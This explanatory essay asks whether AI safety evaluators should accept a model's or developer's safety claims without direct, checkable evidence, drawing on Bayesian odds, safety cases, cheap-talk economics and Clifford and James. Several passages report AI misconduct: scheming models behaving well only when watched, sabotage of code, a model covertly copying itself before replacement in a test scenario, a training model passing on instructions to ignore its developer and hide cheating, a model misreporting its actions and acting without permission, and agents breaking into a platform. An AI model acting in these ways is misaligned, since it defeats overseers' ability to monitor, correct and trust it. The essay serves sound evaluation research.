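# Should AI Safety Evaluations Accept Safety Claims Without Direct Evidence?

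## What a safety claim is and what counts as evidence for it

An AI safety evaluation assesses whether an AI model is safe enough for some use, most often public release. Developers evaluate their own models, and outside organisations and government institutes also evaluate them. Evaluators assess safety claims, which are statements that a model has some safety property, such as "this model does not sabotage the work it is given." Some claims are supported by test results, but others rest only on an assurance from the developer or the model itself, and the evaluator has to decide how much to trust that assurance.

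Suppose an evaluator receives a model that writes software with little supervision. She asks whether it would ever sabotage its work, for example by hiding a flaw in a program, and it says it never would. The developer's staff tell her the same, but nobody has tested the model yet. Although the two answers agree, it is not obvious that she has learned anything about the model.

### Capability and propensity

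The evaluator's claim is about what the model tends to do, not what it is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. A model may know how to guide someone through making a bioweapon and still decline to do it. The same distinction applies to sabotage. Any model that writes good code can probably write subtly bad code, so the evaluator can more or less take that capability for granted. She wants to know whether the model will use it without being asked.

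*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds that more of a capability never makes a model worse at a task, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can. In its example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a model that is too timid or too reckless will miss it. Models can therefore be ranked by capability, and a weaker model can do less harm than a stronger one, other things being equal, but it can be just as inclined to sabotage.

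Claims about propensities are the ones evaluators most often accept on someone's word, largely because they are hard to test properly. A single success proves that a model can do something. Proving that it can't is harder, because a model may have a skill and still fail to show it, a gap between competence and performance that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes. An evaluator can at least try to draw out the skill with better tools, more attempts or extra training on the task, but this approach doesn't work for a propensity. If she orders the model to sabotage a program, she learns whether it obeys orders, not whether it would sabotage the program unprompted. To learn that, she has to observe what it does on its own when sabotage is possible, in enough different situations to draw conclusions about ones she hasn't tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young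 observe that a few tests are enough for a car because it behaves much the same across situations. Evaluators can't assume this of a frontier model, and a handful of serious lapses would be enough to overturn a conclusion that it is safe.

The tools for measuring are also at an early stage. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests often reduce a tendency to a single number, which depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. Many tests also rely on "what would you do" questions with nothing at stake, and some don't distinguish a model's unwillingness from its inability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called the science of evaluating propensities and capabilities "nascent" and judged that current tests could not rule out a given harmful behaviour. It mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in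 Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), called the science "not fully mature". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) was still assembling scales and test items for others to use in future work.

### Claims without tests behind them

When there are no tests, an evaluator can still receive a safety claim as a self-report from the model, a statement from the developer, or an inference from known facts, such as an earlier model's record or the new model's training.

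A self-report is what a model says about its own behaviour, aims or past actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that it is informative only if the model has reliable information about how it would act and reports that information truthfully. They doubt that models meet either condition. A model learns mostly from text that people wrote before it existed, which contains no record of its conduct, and later training does little to reward accurate self-prediction. Even a truthful model could therefore be wrong about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between models' statements about their behaviour and their actual behaviour was only 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation.

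The developer's staff know far more about the model than any outsider, but they also want to sell it. They chose the training data, they have the internal logs, and some of them may have worked with the model for months. It helps to know what their statement is based on. A developer who says that a model does not sabotage its work may be summarising a thousand transcripts that engineers read closely, or may be repeating what the model answered when someone asked. If the developer is only repeating the model's answer, the developer's statement adds no evidence to the model's own.

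Developers commonly infer a model's safety from results on another model, and for some claims this is sound. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results from Gemini 3 Pro. Pro had reached none of the capability levels that Google treats as critical, and Flash was less capable than Pro, so Flash was unlikely to reach them either. This reasoning works because capabilities can be ranked. It would not work for sabotage, because being less capable than a well-behaved model is no reason to expect good behaviour.

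The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code published in 2025 for providers of the most advanced models, allows a similar step. It lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk, and it lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the code. The new model's scores on light benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, but the chapter requires no such scores for propensities. The provider must know of no difference that could foreseeably add materially to the risk, must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, and must leave a wide margin for uncertainty. On a plain reading, a provider could meet the requirement to know of no difference without ever measuring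 the new model's propensities. A model that qualifies is also exempt from independent outside evaluation of the risk in question.

A simpler inference, from training, is that the model works honestly because the developer rewarded honest work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are sceptical of it because developers mostly train this way on short text answers, while an AI agent (a model with tools and memory that acts over many steps) faces very different conditions. They cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a misaligned model, after standard training on human preferences, behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

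### Direct evidence and the evidential weight of a statement

Direct evidence is observation of the property itself, in tests, in use or in the model's internals, that someone other than the claimant can check. For the sabotage claim, it might be logs from ordinary use, or programs that the model wrote when it had the chance to hide a flaw in them and that an independent reviewer then checks line by line. In principle, it might also be a reading of the model's internal activity. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judge that researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough to base a rigorous safety evaluation on them, so for now nearly all the useful evidence is behavioural.

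Direct evidence must be open to checking as well as based on observation. A developer who reports that a model passed five hundred tests provides direct evidence only if they also hand over the transcripts and the means to run the tests again.

Some tests don't qualify either. Many safety benchmarks describe a scenario and ask the model what it would do, so they score a self-report. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference with an imaginary AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short text saying that it has come across an email about its retirement tomorrow and can copy itself in secret, and is asked whether it will. In the working version, the model receives a stream of routine office messages, including lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and gossip about a rival's product, and the news of its replacement is in a cheerful email to staff. Only the working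 version lets evaluators observe the model's propensity, because it shows what the model does without asking it anything.

A model's statement that it is safe can still be evidence. An observation supports a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, and the model's statement is an observation. The strength of the evidence is given by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. A ratio above 1 supports the safety claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the observation is not evidence either way.

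A model's denial that it would sabotage its work is evidence of safety only to the extent that unsafe models would have admitted they would. Suppose every safe model denies it. If every unsafe model also denies it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evaluator learns nothing from the denial. If half of the unsafe models would admit it, a denial is twice as probable from a safe model and the ratio is 2. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models described themselves as more harmful, although *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) documents cases where self-reports did not match behaviour. A model that deliberately hides its tendency would not admit it, so the ratio gets closer to 1 as such models make up more of the unsafe ones. Similarly, a developer's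 assurance is evidence only to the extent that the developer would have kept quiet, or said something else, about an unsafe model.

### Two rules for deciding

Under the evidence-only rule, a safety claim counts as established only when direct evidence supports it. The claim stays open until somebody has observed the property it describes in a way that others can check. The evaluator may use statements and inferences to decide where to look for evidence.

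Under credence-weighting, the evaluator gives the claim a probability and updates it on everything she knows, including statements. She doesn't require any particular kind of evidence, and she goes ahead if the probability is high enough for the decision.

The two rules differ on when to accept a claim, which means deciding to treat it as settled for some purpose, such as release. Acceptance is separate from degree of belief, so an evaluator who follows the evidence-only rule may think a model is 95% likely to be safe and still refuse to sign a document that calls it safe.

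### Bayes' rule in odds form

Credence-weighting needs a method for updating, and Bayes' rule provides one. The rule is easiest to use with odds instead of percentages. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of something mean four chances for it against one chance against, which is a probability of four in five, or 80%. The rule is then a single multiplication:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The old odds express the prior, the probability that the evaluator gives the claim before she counts the evidence in question.

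Yudkowsky (2016) uses a medical test as an example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds that a given patient is sick are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is therefore three times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one, which raises the odds of sickness from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or from a probability of 20% to about 43%. A patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick, because healthy patients were more common to begin with.

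Safety claims are usually meant to reassure, so the negative result is the closer parallel. The test is negative for 10% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, so a negative result is seven times as likely if the patient is healthy. It raises the odds of being healthy from 4:1 to 28:1, a probability of about 97%.

None of this determines what the starting odds should be. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* explains that the rule removes subjectivity from the updating but not from the prior. Two evaluators who agree on every likelihood ratio can still finish with different probabilities if they started with different ones.

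The same arithmetic applies to a model, here with invented numbers. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its work. The odds that it is safe in this respect are then 9 to 1. Next, the model outputs a statement that it would never sabotage anything, and the developer agrees. If those two statements are just as likely when a model is unsafe as when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. To reach odds of 99 to 1, a 99% probability of safety, the evaluator would need evidence eleven times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

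## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is if the model is safe with how probable it is if the model is unsafe, so the evaluator can't estimate one until she has defined "safe". The claim "the model is safe" is too vague because it leaves that definition open. If her software-writing model hides a flaw in a program, the developer can reply that the flaw was harmless, that she tested an old version, that no customer would use the model that way, or that it happened only once. Any of these replies may be fair, but if the developer can still make all of them after the test, no result could have counted against the claim, and a good result is only weak evidence for it.

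### The parts of a testable claim

She can close off most of those replies by agreeing five things with the developer before testing: the behaviour, the exact system, the conditions of use, the rate they will tolerate and the period. With invented details, her claim might become:

> Version 2.1 of the model hides a flaw in its work in no more than 1 in 1,000 ordinary customer programming tasks over the six months after release, when it has a code editor and a terminal and the developer's monitoring is switched on.

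The evaluator still needs a rule for deciding when a model "hides a flaw." Every model writes bugs by accident, so if sabotage requires proof of intent, the developer can call each case an accident. One workable rule is to have the same model review the code in a fresh session, and to count the case if it readily finds a serious flaw that it didn't mention while writing. This will count some accidental bugs as sabotage, but the evaluator and the developer can at least agree on the total.

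Evaluators sometimes ask questions this narrow. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined whether any of three Anthropic models (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) would try to sabotage safety research aimed at adjusting the behaviour of future models. One clear attempt would have answered the question, but finding none would leave open whether the same models sabotage ordinary programming.

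The description of the system should include the safeguards because they can hide the tendency she is asking about. If the model tries to sabotage its work every week and a monitor catches it every time, customers receive clean code even though the model is still inclined to sabotage. Her claim therefore has to cover attempts that the monitor blocks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. A claim about short tasks can pass every test without covering what the model does over many hours.

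The tolerated rate of bad behaviour determines how many cases it takes to refute the claim. If the claim allows a rate of up to 1 in 1,000, a model at exactly that rate would produce at least one case in a batch of 1,000 independent tasks about 63% of the time, so a single case wouldn't refute the claim. Fewer than 4 in 1,000 such batches would contain five or more cases, so an evaluator who found that many could reasonably reject the claim. A single case would refute a claim that the model *never* behaves badly, but no finite number of clean tasks can establish it.

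Some safety findings don't include a rate. In July 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. It found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. New evidence could overturn that finding, but it sets no upper limit on the risk. If the older models schemed too often, a new model that schemed equally often would pass.

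Finally, the claim needs to state the period it covers, because developers change models, prompts and tools after release. After such a change, somebody has to show that the old results still apply.

### How a safety case connects the claim to evidence

A precise claim still needs an argument from the test results to the conclusion. Developers can set this out in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where it will operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to deployment in a given context. Anthropic, which has published sketches of safety cases, wants a "clear and checkable argument" that ideally ends in a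 bound on the probability of catastrophe.

In the evaluator's case, the claim about hidden flaws goes at the top. Below it are smaller claims that together would justify it, each with its own evidence:

- The model hid few enough flaws in the test tasks. The evidence is the transcripts and the reviewers' findings.
- The test tasks resemble the customers' tasks. She can compare them with a sample of real requests.
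- The reviewers would have noticed a hidden flaw. She can plant some herself and count how many they find.
- The developer is releasing the version she tested. A digital fingerprint of the model's files can confirm this.

If the reviewers find only 3 of 10 planted flaws, the claim that the model doesn't sabotage anything loses its support, but it isn't refuted. Laying out the argument this way shows which failures refute the top claim and which only leave it unproven.

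*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to list and justify the assumptions in this middle layer. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it identifies three main assumptions about existing models: that the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands in for, and that the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is the model acting on its own, since it may find routes to harm that no human would think of.

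The list needs to change when the claim is about a propensity. A model that can't solve an easy problem probably can't solve a harder one of the same kind, but good behaviour in a small practice project doesn't imply good behaviour in a bank's payment system. The evaluator also has to replace the assumption about drawing out ability with the assumption that the model behaved in the test as it would have outside it.

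Barnett and Thiergart want third-party experts to review the justifications and development to halt when they are inadequate. If applied strictly, this would stop a lot of work immediately, because they also hold that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions. Their weaker conclusion, that nobody should generalize beyond the specific tests without the justifications, is easier to accept. The evaluator could then report that the model hid no flaws in 500 test tasks, but not that it doesn't hide flaws in general.

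### Arguments from trustworthiness and from deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a safety case can rely on, ordered roughly by how powerful the AI is. An inability argument is that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it couldn't do so given the control measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system behaves well even though it could do serious harm. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers' assertion that the system is safe.

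*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why developers may have to move along this list. Inability and control arguments both need the system's capabilities to stay below some threshold. A control argument, for instance, assumes that the people playing the attacker are at least as good at it as the model, which becomes hard to defend once the model is as capable as human experts. The evaluator has conceded that her model could write subtly bad code, so she can't use an inability argument. A control argument might show that reviewers would catch the bad code, but she needs a trustworthiness argument because she wants to know whether the model would write it.

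*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. If the developer argues that the model is trustworthy, bad behaviour under the conditions named in the safety case refutes the argument. But a scheming model would also behave well whenever it expected someone to be watching, so good behaviour supports the argument only to the extent that a scheming model would have behaved differently.

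A deference argument relies on an AI adviser's judgement. Suppose an evaluator has far too much code to read, so she asks an AI adviser whether the model she is evaluating is safe, and it answers yes. On its own, that answer is another untested claim, but she can test the adviser on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. If the adviser approves 90% of safe models and 20% of sabotaging ones, its approval is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a sabotaging one. That figure applies to her model only if real sabotage resembles the sabotage planted in the test models, and if the adviser has no more reason to mislead her about her model than about those. She therefore needs a trustworthiness argument for the adviser before she can use its answer.

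Investigators already depend on AI judgement to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside researchers investigating it had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the researchers' admission that these analysis agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." The agents sorted evidence and did not certify anyone's safety, but sorting errors could still have affected the conclusions.

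### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people working inside the company for four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement, which lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions.
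2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims are much closer to testable than "our models are safe", although they are brief and give no rates or versions. *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report) adds that Apollo's access covers only specific models and evaluation periods and that OpenAI may withhold some information.

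To refute the claim about training, Apollo Research would have to find tasks on which a model earned more reward by deceiving its grader or hiding what it had done. The case would be stronger if this behaviour also became more common during training. Apollo argued in July 2026 that testing only the finished model is not enough to assess scheming, and that assessors should look at intermediate versions, recorded attempts at training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. According to UA.News, OpenAI will supply much of this, including reasoning traces and rewards.

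In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had passed on unauthorised instructions during training, to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal cheating (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026). This counts against the claim about incentives only if training rewarded the behaviour, or rewarded something that led to it, even though most people would call it subversion. Even with the reward records, Apollo would be taking OpenAI's word that it had handed over every run and dataset that shaped the model.

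If "do not elicit" means never, a single reproducible case of subversion would refute the claim about evaluations and red teaming. Some models would already have trouble meeting that standard. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on joint work with Apollo, reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests across frontier models. "Strong" is harder to define. If nobody defines it beforehand, a developer can dismiss a failed test as unrealistic, and an assessor can present a weak test as reassuring. Apollo could require its tests to catch model organisms trained to subvert their developers before it relies on a clean result. Because Apollo can run these tests itself, it depends less on OpenAI's word, mainly for assurance that the model OpenAI supplies is the one OpenAI uses. Readers of the final report, though, have to trust Apollo about the strength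 of any tests it doesn't publish.

One logged attempt would refute the claim about internal use, so assessors need to agree on what counts as an attempt. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should record an incident as soon as there is intent or an attempt, even if a safeguard stops the model or the model strategically gives up. Under a narrower definition, a model could try repeatedly without any of those tries counting against the claim.

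The claim also depends on complete records. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external deployments, including every internal deployment that uses tools. That leaves some use unmonitored, and Apollo would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened there and in any period before monitoring began.

The claim about detectable reasoning applies only when a model subverts something, so a model that never does can't test it. Apollo would need an actual case, or a model organism that deliberately subverts its developers, and would then check whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning noticed. Subversion with an innocent-looking chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before acting) would refute the claim. Accepting the claim on trust partly means trusting the model's own account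 of its reasoning, which may leave out what drove its behaviour. If the claim fails, internal use is also harder to judge, because a log with no suspicious reasoning would be weak evidence that nothing happened.

### What OpenAI requires before training continues

Safety cases usually concern release, but a model can also do damage during training, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In September 2026 OpenAI published its thinking on safety cases for frontier training runs. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star". It also wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

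His summary of the guidelines covers reviews of training data and grading, containment, monitoring, worst-case stress tests, and checks for models that game or recognise evaluations. OpenAI also wants to prevent training on the chain of thought, which affects whether monitors can rely on it. The guidelines provide for written dissents, pausing or rolling back a run, and approval by the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. All of these would help an evaluator. But the conditions in the summary are procedures and sign-offs. They include no measured rate of misbehaviour at which a run has to stop, so the three approvers could follow every step and still disagree with the evaluator about what the evidence showed.

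By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from internal deployment to outside users. The company says it considers at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This review governs the move to the next stage but doesn't settle when a run already under way must stop. OpenAI set a firmer condition in August, when it kept a significant number of training and evaluation workloads paused until they met a new security standard. An assessor who could see the standard could check that condition, but it concerns the security of the environment, not the model's behaviour.

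OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, sometimes misreporting its own actions and pressing ahead without permission. Reviewers could apply a comparable rule to training by sampling the model's work at every saved version and pausing the run if more than 1 attempt in 1,000 deceived the grader. People could dispute the threshold, but everyone involved would know before the run began what result would stop it.

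## Choosing between an evidence-only rule and weighing by probability

With a precise claim, the evaluator knows what to look for, but she still has to choose whether to wait for direct evidence (the evidence-only rule) or also count the developer's word (credence-weighting). Philosophers were already arguing about this choice in the nineteenth century, and economists later worked out when an interested party's word is informative.

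### The case for requiring evidence

William Clifford argues in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." His example is a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that the ship is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, and he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many voyages and storms it has survived. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe it. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

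The shipowner did have some evidence, since the ship had returned safely from every voyage. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a modern equivalent in the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. Its good record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle that never fails is certain to complete nine flights, but one that fails one time in ten still has about a 39% chance of doing so. The likelihood ratio is only about 2.6, so such a record is weak evidence against a specific warning.

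Clifford cares about habits as well as single mistakes. He argues that someone who already holds a belief can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt, and that a person who is careless about what he believes encourages his neighbours to lie to him. The second point applies to evaluators because once a developer learns that an assurance is enough, they have less reason to pay for tests, and the next developer has even less. An evaluator who considers each model separately can easily miss this effect.

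Economists have a more exact argument about the value of an assurance. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) modelled someone with private information who sends a message to someone else, who then takes a decision that affects them both. The message costs nothing to send, which economists call "cheap talk". They showed that if the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two parties' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem stands.

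*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), for students at MIT, sets out a simple version that is easy to work through with numbers. Suppose the developer knows how safe a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The evaluator wants to grant a level of access equal to that value, the developer always wants 0.1 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from the level it wants. If the evaluator believed any number she was given, the developer would always add 0.1. The most the developer can credibly tell her is whether the value is below or above 0.3. She then grants the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no developer gains by misreporting which side of 0.3 the value is on. If the developer wanted 0.05 more, they could credibly distinguish three ranges. If they wanted 0.25 more,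 even the two-way report would not be credible, and the evaluator would learn nothing.

Safety claims can be even less informative when the decision is simply whether to release a model. Wolitzky notes that when the sender always wants the receiver to choose the same thing, no message carries information in equilibrium. If a claim made release more likely, developers of unsafe models would make it too, and its likelihood ratio would fall to 1. Few developers fit this description perfectly, because one that released a model that commits sabotage could lose its customers and end up in court. Their interests partly overlap with the evaluator's, so their claims can carry some information.

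Cheap talk can also be informative when it compares two things. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good he sells, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, a developer with two candidate versions might tell the truth about which is safer without giving useful information about whether either is safe enough. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, though. If the developer slightly preferred to sell the faster version, that preference could determine which one it called safer.

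All of this assumes that nobody can check the message. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, studied the opposite case, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two cases as the extremes of a continuum. Suppose five developers have models of grades 1 to 5, and each can prove their grade at no cost. If they all stay silent, the evaluator assumes the average grade, 3. The developer with the 5 therefore reveals their grade, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.5. The developers with the 4 and the 3 then reveal theirs, followed by the developer with the 2. Only the developer with the 1 stays silent, and the evaluator can infer the grade from that silence.

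The same reasoning applies when the developer could copy the logs of the model's ordinary work in an afternoon but refuses. If 90% of developers with safe models would hand over the logs, and 30% of those with unsafe models would, then a refusal has a probability of 10% if the model is safe and 70% if it isn't. This 1:7 ratio lowers the evaluator's odds that the model is safe from 9:1 to about 1.3:1. The inference is much weaker if the logs contain customers' secrets or if nobody kept any. Under the evidence-only rule, an unsupported claim remains unproven, but an evaluator who weighs by probability also counts the refusal against it.

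The last advantage of a fixed standard is that other people can check whether the evaluator kept to it. If she announces beforehand that she will reject the claim over five hidden flaws in 1,000 test tasks, anyone with the transcripts can count them. But if she relies on her own probability, a persistent developer may persuade her to raise it from 98% to 99.1%, and no outsider could distinguish that from an honest update. Clifford makes a version of this argument in *The Ethics of Belief*. He thinks a layman may believe a chemist about a reaction partly because other chemists question and test such results.

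### The case for weighing everything

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will To Believe* (1897), replied to Clifford that our two duties in forming opinions, to believe what is true and to avoid error, can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

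James's better argument concerns what he calls forced options, choices that can't be avoided. Someone asked to call his theory true or false can decline to answer, but when the choice is to accept something or go without it, declining means going without. The evaluator faces a forced option when the launch date arrives. If she won't sign until she has evidence, customers go without the model, just as they would if she had found it unsafe. If it was safe, they lose the benefit of using it.

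But James gives no support for believing a model's denial. He lets our "passional nature" settle only questions that evidence can't settle, and evidence can at least bear on whether a model sabotages its work. He also accepts that scientists can nearly always wait for evidence. An evaluator's position is closer to his other example, a court that has to decide on the best evidence attainable at the time. James adds that believing something sometimes helps make it true, as when passengers on a train resist robbers because each expects the others to join in. A developer who is trusted might become more open, but trusting a finished model doesn't change what it tends to do.

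Clifford concedes that people often have a duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because acting and watching the results gives them better evidence. The two men therefore disagree more about what to believe than about what to do, which is mainly what the evaluator has to decide.

If both mistakes are costly, she can put numbers on them. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model costs 1,000 and withholding a safe one costs 10, in whatever unit she likes, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be her probability that the model is safe. The expected costs are:

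**release: 1,000 × (1 − *p*)**

**withhold: 10 × *p***

Release is the better choice when 1,000 × (1 − *p*) is less than 10 × *p*. Dividing both sides by 10 × (1 − *p*) gives:

***p* / (1 − *p*) > 100**

The left-hand side is the odds of safety, so she should release the model only if those odds exceed 100 to 1, a probability of slightly more than 99%. At her current odds of 9 to 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of 100, compared with 9 for withholding it. To exceed 100 to 1, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 100/9, or about 11.1.

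An evaluator can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, so ratios of 2 and 6 make 12. This requires the pieces to be independent of each other given whether the model is safe, and they aren't when the developer repeats what the model said. The calculation also allows only two choices, but in practice the evaluator can usually ask for more tests or a smaller release.

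The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for using all the evidence in 1967. He showed that for someone who acts on expected value, free evidence never makes a decision worse on average, judged before the evidence arrives, and makes it better if some result would change the decision. Suppose a test passes 90% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, and that of every 1,000 models like the one the evaluator is judging, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Without the test, she withholds them all, for a loss of 900 × 10, or 9,000. With it, she releases the 810 safe models and 5 unsafe ones that pass, and withholds the rest. The total loss is then 5,900, made up of 5 × 1,000 for the unsafe models she releases and 90 × 10 for the safe ones she withholds. The test therefore reduces the loss by about 3.1 per model, and it is worth running if running it adds a loss smaller than that.

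Good's argument also applies to weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator has a test result with a likelihood ratio of 6 and a statement from the developer whose ratio really is 2. The test alone raises the odds of safety to 54 to 1, and she withholds. The statement raises them to 108 to 1, at which releasing has an expected loss of about 9.2 and withholding about 9.9. If she refuses to count the statement, she makes a slightly worse choice.

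The weak point is the assumption that the statement has a ratio of 2. Good's result requires her to know how strong the evidence is, and it covers a single decision-maker, without a developer who adapts to her choices. If developers learn that the statement can change her decision, more of those with unsafe models will make it, and the ratio will fall towards 1. A test result is harder to fake, though it may not mean what it appears to mean.

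### Whether testimony needs independent support

Evaluators who weigh statements by probability must decide how much to trust a speaker they have never checked. David Hume argued in 1748 that people are right to rely on testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid disagreed in 1764, arguing that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that a child who began by doubting everything would never learn much. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), argued that nobody could do the checking that Hume's view seems to require, because people can confirm only a tiny share of the reports they depend on, and much of the evidence they would use also comes from other people.

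Clifford is closer to Hume, but he is more willing to accept testimony than his famous sentence suggests. *The Ethics of Belief* says a listener needs reasonable grounds for trusting the speaker's honesty, knowledge and judgement. He may believe an Arctic explorer who reports the temperature and sea depth at a place he visited, but he shouldn't believe an old whaler who says the ice is 300 feet thick all the way to the Pole, because the whaler had no way to find out, however honest he is. A developer who reports that engineers read a thousand transcripts and found no sabotage is like the explorer, while one who promises that the model will never sabotage anything is like the whaler. Clifford applies the same test to a crowd, so if ten employees all heard a claim from one colleague, their testimony counts only as much as that colleague's.

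Clifford therefore wouldn't endorse the evidence-only rule as evaluators might apply it. He would let the evaluator believe the report about the transcripts if she had grounds for trusting the developer on that point, but the rule requires that she or someone else outside the company be able to look at the transcripts. The stricter requirement needs its own defence, and the developer's financial interest provides one. Clifford refuses to draw historical conclusions from documents written by people known to have forged other documents and suppressed inconvenient facts. Most developers are nothing like forgers, but they have a motive to leave things out, and the evaluator often can't tell whether they did.

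Reid's view doesn't help much with models because it rests on how humans naturally speak and learn, while a model's statements result from training. Hume's requirement therefore still applies, and the evaluator would first need evidence that models trained this way report accurately on themselves.

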